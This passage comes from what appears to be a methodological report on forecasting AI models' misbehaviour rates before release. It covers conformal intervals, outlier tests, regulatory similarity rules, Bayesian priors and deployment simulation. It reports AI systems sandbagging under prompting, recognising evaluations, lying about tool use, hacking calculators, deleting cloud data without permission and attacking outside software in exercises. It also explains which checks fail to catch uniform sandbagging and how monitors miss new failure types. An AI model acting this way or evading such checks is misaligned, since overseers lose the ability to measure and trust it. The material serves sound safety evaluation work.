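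These allowances can be read as the chance that the next model is of an entirely new kind. If that chance is 5% and the model otherwise comes from the old population, the total variation distance is at most 5 points. An evaluator who puts the chance at 10% or more can't justify a finite 90% interval in this way, and 10% may well be too low for a release that its developer describes as a major advance.

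*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated several methods on clean photographs and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target as the corruption grew. The robust methods, which allow for a fixed amount of shift, performed better, but all of them deteriorated because the shift eventually exceeded that allowance. Larger allowances produced larger sets of possible answers.

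*C-GRPO* (2026) trained and calibrated a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on school mathematics problems, then used it to test the total variation bound. On graduate-level science questions, coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. Coverage can thus fall by less than the worst case, but a severe shift makes the minimum so low that exceeding it is weak evidence that an interval is reliable.

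Total variation can be too pessimistic because it doesn't account for how far the errors move. If every error grew by a tenth of a point, the total variation distance could be large even though the interval would need to widen only slightly. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead bounds the lost coverage by how far the errors move. The method uses unlabelled data from the new population. For an evaluator, this data would be the characteristics of many new models.

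Evaluators can also calibrate for the worst of several known groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on data from 26 domains, mixed in different proportions. Ordinary intervals missed their coverage target for some mixtures. Calibrating for the worst domain met the target for every mixture but covered far more cases than necessary, while methods that estimated the mixture kept coverage closer to the target. All these methods require new cases to come from domains already in the data, so they could help with a new mixture of familiar kinds of model but not with an unfamiliar kind.

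Back-tests offer some evidence about how large an allowance should be. Suppose an evaluator calibrates 90% intervals on older models and finds that they contain the true rates for only 22 of 27 later models, or 81%. The 9-point shortfall suggests a shift of at least that size. But with only 27 models, the shortfall has a standard error of about 7 points, so the evaluator could not rule out no shift or a shift of more than 20 points.

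## Checking whether the new model lies outside the population

Weighting helps only if the reference population contains some models similar to the new one. An evaluator can check this before measuring the outcome, using the characteristics and probe responses already collected for the forecast. The available checks use different definitions of similarity, so a model can pass one and fail another.

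### Distance from the reference models

The simplest check uses the distance from the new model to its nearest reference model, which an evaluator using the Data Kernel Perspective Space already has. To judge whether that distance is large, the evaluator compares it with the same distance for every other model. In the earlier example, the new model N and models A and B are each 1 unit from their nearest neighbour, while C is 5 units from its nearest neighbour. N therefore looks ordinary, but C would have looked like an outlier if it had been the model under test.

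This check requires almost nothing beyond the probe responses, and it can find a model in a gap inside the range as well as one beyond the edge. But it counts every difference in the responses, relevant or not. A model that writes much longer refusals may be far from all its neighbours and still refuse the same requests. One close neighbour is also weak support for a forecast, as the three unusual models in the jailbreak study showed. The evaluator should therefore also look at, for example, the distance to the fifth nearest model.

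Mahalanobis distance measures how far a model is from the average of the references, taking into account how much each characteristic varies and how the characteristics correlate. For two characteristics, with z₁ and z₂ measured in standard deviations from the average and a correlation of ρ,

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose coding and science scores have a correlation of 0.9. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.5. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in coding and 1.5 below in science has a distance of 6.7, although neither score is unusual by itself.

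In a linear regression, the same quantity determines leverage, which shows how much a forecast suffers from being far from the data. With n reference models and a typical error of σ, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (1 + 1/n + d²/(n − 1))

With 50 references, the expected error is 3% larger than σ for the model that is strong in both subjects and 39% larger for the one with the odd combination. These figures assume that the fitted line still holds where the new model lies, and leverage doesn't measure whether it does.

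Mahalanobis distance also requires more reference models than characteristics, and many more for a stable estimate. An evaluator with 79 models cannot apply it directly to thousands of features of the models' responses. It can also miss gaps within the reference population. If half the references are small chat models and half are large agents, a model halfway between the two groups has a small distance because it is close to the overall average, even though no reference resembles it.

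### Differences that the fitted factors hide

Because there are few earlier models to compare, evaluators usually reduce each model's profile to a few factors. These factors capture the ways in which earlier models differed most, but a new model may differ from them in a way that they hardly differed from each other. Suppose an evaluator has recorded how often five models refuse the same harmful requests in chat and when working as agents with software tools.

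| Model | Refusals in chat | Refusals as an agent | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 49% | 50% | 1 |
| B | 59% | 61% | 60% | −1 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| D | 79% | 81% | 80% | −1 |
| E | 91% | 89% | 90% | 1 |
| New | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20 |

Among the five references, the average of the two rates accounts for 99.6% of the variation, so the evaluator keeps only that factor. On this factor, the new model has the same value as C and is exactly in the middle of the population, so its nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances are both zero. Yet unlike any of the references, it refuses far less often as an agent than in chat.

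The difference appears only in the residual, the part of the profile that the factor cannot reproduce. Here the residual is half the difference between the two rates, and the new model's is 20 times the largest among the references. Measuring distance on both columns would also have given a warning, but a weaker one, because that distance includes the ordinary variation between strict and lenient models. The new model is 20 points from C, while the references are about 10 points from their nearest neighbours.

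Calculating a residual requires no further testing, but the evaluator has to keep the full profile. Helm and colleagues reduced the models' responses to eight coordinates in most of their experiments, so a new model could look ordinary on all eight and still differ in a direction they don't capture. The share of variation that the factors explain can't rule this out, because it describes only the earlier models.

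Small samples can make the residual noisy. If each refusal rate came from 50 requests, sampling error alone would typically produce half-differences of about 4.6 points, enough to hide a modest real change. A more serious limitation is that the check works only if the evaluator recorded the relevant characteristic, since without the agent column the new model would have looked like E.

Disagreement among predictors can expose the same problem. Suppose the five references' failure rates on another test fall evenly from 20% for A to 4% for E. A regression on chat refusals and a regression on agent refusals give forecasts that differ by less than a point for each reference, but for the new model the first forecasts 4% and the second 20%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used this kind of disagreement when they estimated how far off each BenchPress prediction was likely to be.

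Comparing predictors takes only some extra computation, but their agreement is reassuring only if the predictors use different information. Several predictors that all relied on the average refusal rate would all predict 12% for the new model, without showing that its profile is unlike any on record.

### Improbable patterns of answers

Evaluators can use item response theory to check which questions a model answers safely, as well as how many. The three harmful requests in the earlier example have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 2 each. If one model refuses only the easiest request, which most models refuse, and another refuses only the hardest, which most models comply with, both receive a θ of about −0.35. At that θ, the second model's answers are about 55 times less probable than the first's.

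Person-fit statistics measure this kind of mismatch. The one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used is

l_z = (l − E[l]) / SD[l]

Here l is the log of the probability of the model's actual answers at its estimated θ. E[l] and SD[l] are the mean and standard deviation of l over all the answers a model with that θ might give. In the example, l_z is 0.75 for the expected pattern and −3.7 for the odd one.

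Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the statistic to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently under evaluation. They induced this behaviour with system prompts, telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every request, only in the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The models then answered 196 requests from HarmBench. The researchers flagged a run if l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of the 171 ordinary models.

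| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Rise in estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| After a trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 (median) |

Selective caution produces unusual patterns, but a model that is cautious about everything looks much like a strict model. The check flagged only 18% and 20% of the uniformly cautious runs with two of the three prompt wordings, not far above the 10% false-alarm rate. It flagged 70% with the third, which offered the model an incentive.

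This is a serious weakness if models suspect they are being tested as often as the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did. A model that became more cautious whenever it suspected a test would be more cautious for almost the whole test, and person-fit is worst at detecting that behaviour.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detected uniform caution better by comparing θ from a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model. The comparison caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and combining it with person-fit caught 94 to 97% of runs of every type. But a new model has no earlier estimate. An evaluator could use its predecessor's θ instead, but then couldn't tell sandbagging from a developer's decision to make the new model stricter.

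Even the good detection rates for selective caution may overstate how reliable the check is. Suppose 5% of models sandbag this way, and the check catches 93% of them while also flagging 10% of the others. Only about a third of the flagged models would be sandbagging. The experiments also used models that were prompted to sandbag, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to evade the check may be harder to catch.

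A related check can detect changes behind an API, the interface customers use to access a hosted model. A provider may change the model, its numerical precision or its software without changing the model's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 API listings to 500 questions each and matched them to stored responses. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and declined to separate two listings that appeared to be the same model under different names.

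One listing's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.0% expected from repeated sampling. The conclusion that the listing had changed depends on the 2.0% figure. TruthfulQA's automatic scoring is so sensitive that repeated results from the same listing typically differed on 25% of questions, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. An evaluator therefore has to measure ordinary variation with the same questions and scoring method before treating a difference as a change.

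A response fingerprint of this kind shows whether a system is still the one an old forecast was made for. If a model announced as new matched an older model's fingerprint, that would suggest it is the older model under another name. A mismatch confirms that the model is different, but doesn't show that its failure rate will be hard to predict.

### How unusual is unusual enough?

Each check produces a number, and the evaluator then has to decide how large a number should cause concern. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a test that works with any measure of unusualness:

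p = (1 + number of reference models at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1)

A new model that is exchangeable with the n reference models has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 5% or less, by the same rank argument as for conformal intervals. This bound requires the evaluator either to develop the measure on separate models or to calculate it in a way that treats all n + 1 models alike.

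With 79 references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/80, or 0.0125. If the evaluator uses 40 of them to fit the factors and 39 for the test, it rises to 0.025. With seven references, it is 0.125, so the evaluator cannot flag any model at the 5% level, even one that has nothing in common with the others. A model may therefore pass only because there are few references. A 5% test needs at least 19 references and a 1% test needs at least 99, the same as for two-sided conformal intervals with 95% and 99% coverage.

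Even with 19 reference models, passing the check is weak evidence that a new model belongs to the same population. Suppose the reference models' unusualness scores follow a normal distribution, and a new kind of model has scores centred two standard deviations higher with the same spread. Such a model must score higher than all 19 references to be flagged, which happens only about 56% of the time.

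A few unusual models in the reference set make outliers even harder to detect. Bates and colleagues assume that the reference data contain no outliers, but a collection of AI models may well contain some. Suppose four of the 79 reference models are very unusual. A new model that is more unusual than the other 75, but less unusual than those four, has a p-value of 5/80, or 0.0625, so the test does not flag it at the 5% level.

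The problem remains after weighting by the density ratio. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generating designs with statistical guarantees, notes that other researchers have extended the test to covariate shift. In this weighted version, the smallest possible p-value is the new model's share of the total weight. That share was 17% in the earlier example with four large agents and 36 small chat models, so the evaluator could not flag any large agent at the 5% level.

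Like conformal coverage, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible reference collections. With 79 independent models in each collection, the rate varies between collections with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of possible collections, such as 90%, but these can make real outliers harder to detect.

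An evaluator may also want to know whether a whole batch of releases has drifted, even if no single model stands out. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, is unreliable here because it assumes the p-values are independent, and these all depend on the same references. Bates and colleagues prove that with three times as many new cases as references, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time in large samples. Their formula gives about 8% for 27 new models and 79 references. Adjusting the test's cutoff corrects the excess false alarms.

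The assumption of exchangeability is a more basic problem for frontier models because evaluators single them out for their capability. If the measure of unusualness is a capability score, every record-breaking model gets the smallest possible p-value, and the evaluator learns nothing new from the test.

### False alarms and missed changes

A model can look new and still be easy to predict. The observational scaling laws held for Llama 3.1 405B, even though a check on size would have flagged it as much larger than the models used to fit them. Such a false alarm leads to some unnecessary testing and perhaps a delay.

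The opposite error, in which a model looks familiar but its behaviour has changed (concept shift), is more dangerous. Suppose a new model refuses 79% of harmful requests in chat and 81% as an agent, the same rates as model D. D damages files in 8% of long tasks, but the new model does so in 40%, because its training rewarded finishing a task regardless of the consequences. The new model's distance, residual and p-value all look ordinary, and any predictor based on the refusal rates gives it the same forecast as D.

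All the checks depend on the characteristics X, so if new models have the same distribution of X as the old ones, a 5% test will flag them no more than 5% of the time, however much P(Y | X) has changed. A better measure of distance or more references would not solve this. Recording more characteristics might, if the developer disclosed the change in training, but the evaluator would have to know which details to ask for.

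Checking a new model's characteristics can give a useful warning when the change has an observable effect. For example, the first reasoning models wrote far longer solutions than earlier models, so a check on length could have shown that they were different. Pairwise judging badly underestimated these models' mathematical ability, but the length check could not have predicted the size of that error, or even that there would be one.

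Finding a change that leaves no such trace requires measuring outcomes from the new model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how direct tests changed the company's assessment. In August, a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

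### What regulators and developers count as similar

Regulators and developers have their own criteria for deciding whether an earlier assessment is enough. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer judges whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" for one systemic risk at a time, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The exact conditions are:

1. The developer foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
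2. Scores on light benchmarks, covering both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error and apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

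The EU's AI Office must have received a report on the full assessment that found the reference model's risks acceptable, unless that model predates the chapter. The developer must also have sufficient visibility into how the reference model works and behaves. The chapter assumes developers have this visibility into their own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable. If the model later loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment work it had skipped.

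The benchmark condition checks whether a new model falls within the range of earlier models, and its strictness depends on how far the new model may score above its reference. Suppose the two are equally capable and the new model takes ten independent benchmarks. With no margin, the chance that it doesn't outscore the reference on any of them is about 0.1%, so the rule would almost always give a false alarm. Allowing a margin of two standard errors on each benchmark raises the chance of passing to about 79%, but also lets through some models that are more capable than the reference. The chapter recommends a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty but gives no figure.

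Any lower score also passes, even if the model is deliberately underperforming. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring developers to run evaluations in ways that minimise the risk of this sandbagging.

The third condition covers only known changes in behaviour. A model with the same capabilities as its reference but a new tendency to damage files meets the condition until someone discovers the tendency. The developer must still run its own evaluations, which may reveal the problem. However, "similarly safe or safer" status exempts the developer from obtaining independent external evaluation before release and from giving external evaluators free access afterwards. Outsiders are then less likely to collect data that would reveal an error in the developer's judgement. The developer must justify the status in its report to the AI Office, and serious incidents involving the model or a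 similar one can be grounds for revising that report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. Because the comparison is not just with the previous model, small gains over several releases can together require a new analysis.

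This rule would not apply to a public model that was no more capable but had worse tendencies. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its public models but appear only every three to six months. The rule for internal models is broader because it is based on risk. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research could "significantly exceed" those already analysed. A change in behaviour can trigger this rule, but only after Anthropic finds the change.

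Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It treats an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model meets the European test of similarity. The European exemption for unchanged models is narrower because it also requires that the model's propensities and affordances, such as access to tools, have not changed. OpenAI could therefore skip the routine update for a model whose behaviour had changed but whose capabilities had not, although it also promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined.

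OpenAI's rule for new models is more cautious. All models covered by the framework undergo evaluations before deployment, and the company has treated some models as crossing a capability threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Under this policy, OpenAI accepts false alarms to miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and it relies on tests of the new model instead of the model's resemblance to old ones.

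Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Here too, a change in behaviour without a gain in capability would not trigger a new assessment.

Earlier rules used numerical thresholds. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts better methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic also had a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 its techniques could not confidently predict what would happen within it. Replacing the number with a judgement is defensible, because a sixfold increase has no fixed relation to a model's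 behaviour. But an outsider with the training figures could have checked whether a model had passed the sixfold mark, whereas the terms "significantly" and "material" leave the decision largely to the developer.

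## Combining the prediction with direct tests of the new model

A new model can have familiar characteristics and still behave differently from its predecessors, so evaluators also have to test its behaviour directly. Combining the test results with the forecast is simple when they agree, but harder when they conflict. Ordinary shrinkage pulls the estimate for the new model toward the forecast based on earlier models, which can obscure a clear warning in the test results.

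### When the tests contradict the forecast

Suppose earlier models misbehaved in about 2% of trials, and the differences between them justify a Beta(2, 98) prior for the next model. A Beta distribution describes beliefs about an unknown rate. This one influences the estimate as much as 2 failures in 100 trials would, and it leaves only a 5% chance that the true rate is above 4.7%. The new model then misbehaves in 8 of 50 trials, or 16%.

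Full pooling adds the two records, which gives a failure rate of (2 + 8) / (100 + 50), or 6.7%. The earlier models get two-thirds of the weight regardless of what the 50 trials show. But if the prior were right, 8 or more failures in 50 trials would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. If the new model kept failing 16% of the time, the evaluator would need to run 1,300 trials on it before the pooled estimate reached 15%.

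A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the new model doesn't belong to the population. Here the evaluator gives half the weight to Beta(2, 98) and half to Beta(1, 1), a flat prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under Beta(2, 98), the probability of exactly 8 failures in 50 trials is 0.048%. Under the flat prior, all 51 possible counts are equally likely, so the probability is 1/51, or 1.96%. Bayes' rule then gives

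weight left on the population = (0.5 × 0.048) / (0.5 × 0.048 + 0.5 × 1.96) = 2.4%

estimate = 0.024 × 6.7% + 0.976 × 17.3% = 17%

The 17.3% is the estimate from the flat prior alone, (1 + 8) / (2 + 50). It is slightly above the observed 16% because the flat prior has a mean of 50%.

| Failures in 50 trials | Full pooling | Weight left on the population | Mixture estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 94% | 2.1% |
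| 4 | 4.0% | 58% | 6.4% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 2.4% | 17% |

Data from the earlier models still improve the evaluator's estimate if the new model fails once, but hardly affect it if the new model fails eight times. Four failures leave real doubt about whether the new model belongs to the same population as the earlier ones. In that case, the evaluator should report both component estimates, 4.0% and 9.6%, because their average alone doesn't show that doubt.

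These priors come from medical statistics, where Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed them in 2014 to supplement a clinical trial's control group with data from earlier trials. Many other methods also use the results to determine how much to borrow. Of the 218 methods that Wang and colleagues found, 184 are Bayesian, and 164 of those adjust the weight on the source population according to how well it agrees with the target. The other 20 Bayesian methods fix the weight in advance.

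The power prior, for example, raises the likelihood of the source data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.1, the earlier models' record would count as about 10 trials instead of 100, and the estimate would be (0.2 + 8) / (10 + 50), or 13.7%. Statisticians can also estimate the power from the data, so that it falls when results from the two populations differ. Wang and colleagues caution that how well this works depends on the amount of data and the choice of priors. Their review excludes papers without outcome data from the target population, so its methods supplement direct tests rather than replace them.

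The estimate also depends on the starting weight. If the evaluator had given the population 90% of the weight, eight failures would have reduced that to 18% and the estimate would be 15.4%. If the evaluator had started at 99%, the same failures would have reduced it to 71% and the estimate would be 9.8%. The evaluator should therefore choose the weight before seeing any results, and should not set it higher than the chance that the new model is of a familiar kind.

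The mixture also lowers the estimated failure rate after unexpectedly good results, which can be dangerous. Suppose earlier models failed 20% of the time, represented by a Beta(20, 80) prior, and the new model fails in none of 50 trials. The estimate then falls to 2%, which is reasonable if the model has improved but wrong if it behaved better because it recognised the trials as tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. An evaluator should therefore need more evidence to lower a forecast of misbehaviour than to raise it.

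### Replaying old conversations with the new model

Direct tests are more useful for forecasting when their prompts resemble what users will ask. Williams and colleagues get such prompts by replaying a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation. Once the new model has written the next response in each conversation, they:

1. search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour;
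2. count each known kind with a fixed grader, itself a language model, and use the resulting rate as the forecast;
3. apply the same grader to real conversations after release and compare the rates.

Only the situations come from the previous model's record, and all the graded behaviour comes from the new model. The forecast therefore depends on users bringing similar requests to both models, but not on the models behaving alike.

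The main study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hateful content or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as inventing the results of a search. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 and checked the forecasts against about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 2026. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results do not cover some of the riskier uses.

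They registered three hypotheses in advance: that simulation would predict the rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, that it would also do better than forecasts based on OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses.

Williams and colleagues first registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. GPT-5.4 had already been released by then, so an evaluator could not have used these final forecasts in the release decision.

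### How the GPT-5.4 forecasts turned out

Simulation was no better on average than the no-change forecast (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the first hypothesis. The table shows some of the largest differences as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (no-change forecast) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
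| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The registered score measures how unlikely the observed counts were under each forecast, so common misbehaviour affects it much more than rare misbehaviour. Simulation lost heavily on invented facts and gained almost as much on lying about tools. It would have been ahead on average if invented facts were excluded, and much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. An earlier version of the analysis had a p-value of 0.20, partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With so few influential categories, the test is weak evidence of which forecast will do better for the next model.

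Simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where rates had moved by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. This is useful, since large changes matter most to a release decision, but the comparison favours simulation because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group. Nobody knows before release which categories will be in that group. If the two forecasts were equally good, simulation would still be more accurate in at least eight of the 11 categories about 11% of the time.

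The evidence is stronger on whether rates will rise or fall. Across three releases, harmful-content rates changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

In six of nine categories, simulation predicted the size of the rates in GPT-5.4 more accurately than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmation of their second hypothesis.

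The third hypothesis held, since an automated search of the real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The search would also have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rarer problems.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The worst was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where the method predicted a large fall but the rate more than tripled. Assuming no change would have produced an error of only 3.2-fold.

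### Separating the sources of error

This kind of forecast can fail because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate these two causes, after GPT-5.4's release Williams and colleagues also had it replay its own conversations. Any difference between the rates in that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates had to come from the simulation, since the model and the requests were the same. The difference between GPT-5.4's rates when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and when replaying its own showed the effect of the change in requests.

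This comparison showed that most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the set-up. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the responses and the live product's software, which they have since fixed. If they are right, engineering can remove much of the error. The two kinds of error can also cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

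Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable. In the typical category, a model's rate varied more from week to week than from one release to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but a forecast made before release can't account for those changes either.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the agent's tool responses. When that model had only basic information, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

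Outside evaluators without access to OpenAI's private conversations can use public ones. Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. This accuracy is better than chance but too low to base a release decision on.

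### Whether the new model notices

Realistic prompts also make a test harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of tests for scheming.

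This advantage may be shrinking, at least for agents. On simulated coding tasks inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in cases where neither model showed awareness. Awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for Astra's better results, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

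Even a perfectly realistic simulation covers only what people asked of earlier models, which is why Williams and colleagues warn about step changes in what models can do. For example, if a new model can run a company's finances unsupervised, conversations with an earlier model that couldn't will contain few situations in which a model could steal the money.

OpenAI's card for Astra also shows how much results depend on the situation tested. UK AISI placed the model in simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access. Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Ordinary coding tasks would rarely create that situation, so replaying them would reveal little about this behaviour.

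### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but outsiders have had little chance to check them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that 56 in 100,000 responses would break the company's harassment policy before other safeguards took effect. It called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. Two months later, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates because it had since changed the simulation too much.

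The new card predicted 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the figure published earlier for GPT-5.5. Yet the card's simulation found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the gap probably reflects changes in measurement rather than a large improvement in safety.

OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that biases common to both cancel out. In the GPT-5.4 study, simulations estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the same correction would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the actual rate of 110.

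For GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content, 40% fewer harmful mental health responses and 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once. At its threshold of p < 0.1, testing 20 categories could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

That card does report the outcome of one forecast. In simulations that replayed OpenAI's own coding work, Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an almost finished version of Sol, so this was an easier test than predicting the behavior of a model that nobody had used.

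The Astra card repeated the exercise on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 30% to 70%. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, despite receiving fewer flags overall. OpenAI presents the results as a signal about internal use, not as a measure of the model's safety for customers.

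### Failures too rare to observe

Direct tests provide little reassurance about rare failures. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p, which is close to 3/n. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 if one trial fails.

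Those trials must also be independent. Suppose the evaluator runs 3,000 prompts 100 times each, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is about 6, so the 300,000 responses count as about 50,000 independent ones, and the upper limit is 6 in 100,000.

Missed failures weaken the limit further, and a monitor may miss more of them when they are of a new kind. In one check for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed the description of a known type of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions. The monitor then classified fewer than half of the serious cases as serious. If a monitor misses half of all failures, an evaluator needs twice as many trials with no detected failures to establish the same limit.

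Using real conversations doesn't avoid the problem. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Even with 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only those with rates above about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Results from earlier models can help, but only if the evaluator assumes that the new model probably resembles them. Suppose the earlier models fail once in 100,000 uses, and the evaluator thinks there is a 95% chance that the new model does too and a 5% chance that it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 5% chance falls to about 0.3%. If the worse rate were once in 20,000, the same trials would reduce the 5% chance only to 4.5%. A few thousand tests can therefore all but rule out a very large increase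 in the failure rate, but any claim that the rate is as low as 1 in 100,000 still depends almost entirely on the earlier models.

### Forecasting over the number of queries

Another approach gets more information from each test by estimating how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer, as well as recording whether it did. A query that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a modest number of queries and use the results to predict the highest elicitation probability among many more.

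The forecast rests on a regularity in the most dangerous queries. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then

−log(−log p(n)) ≈ A + B × log n

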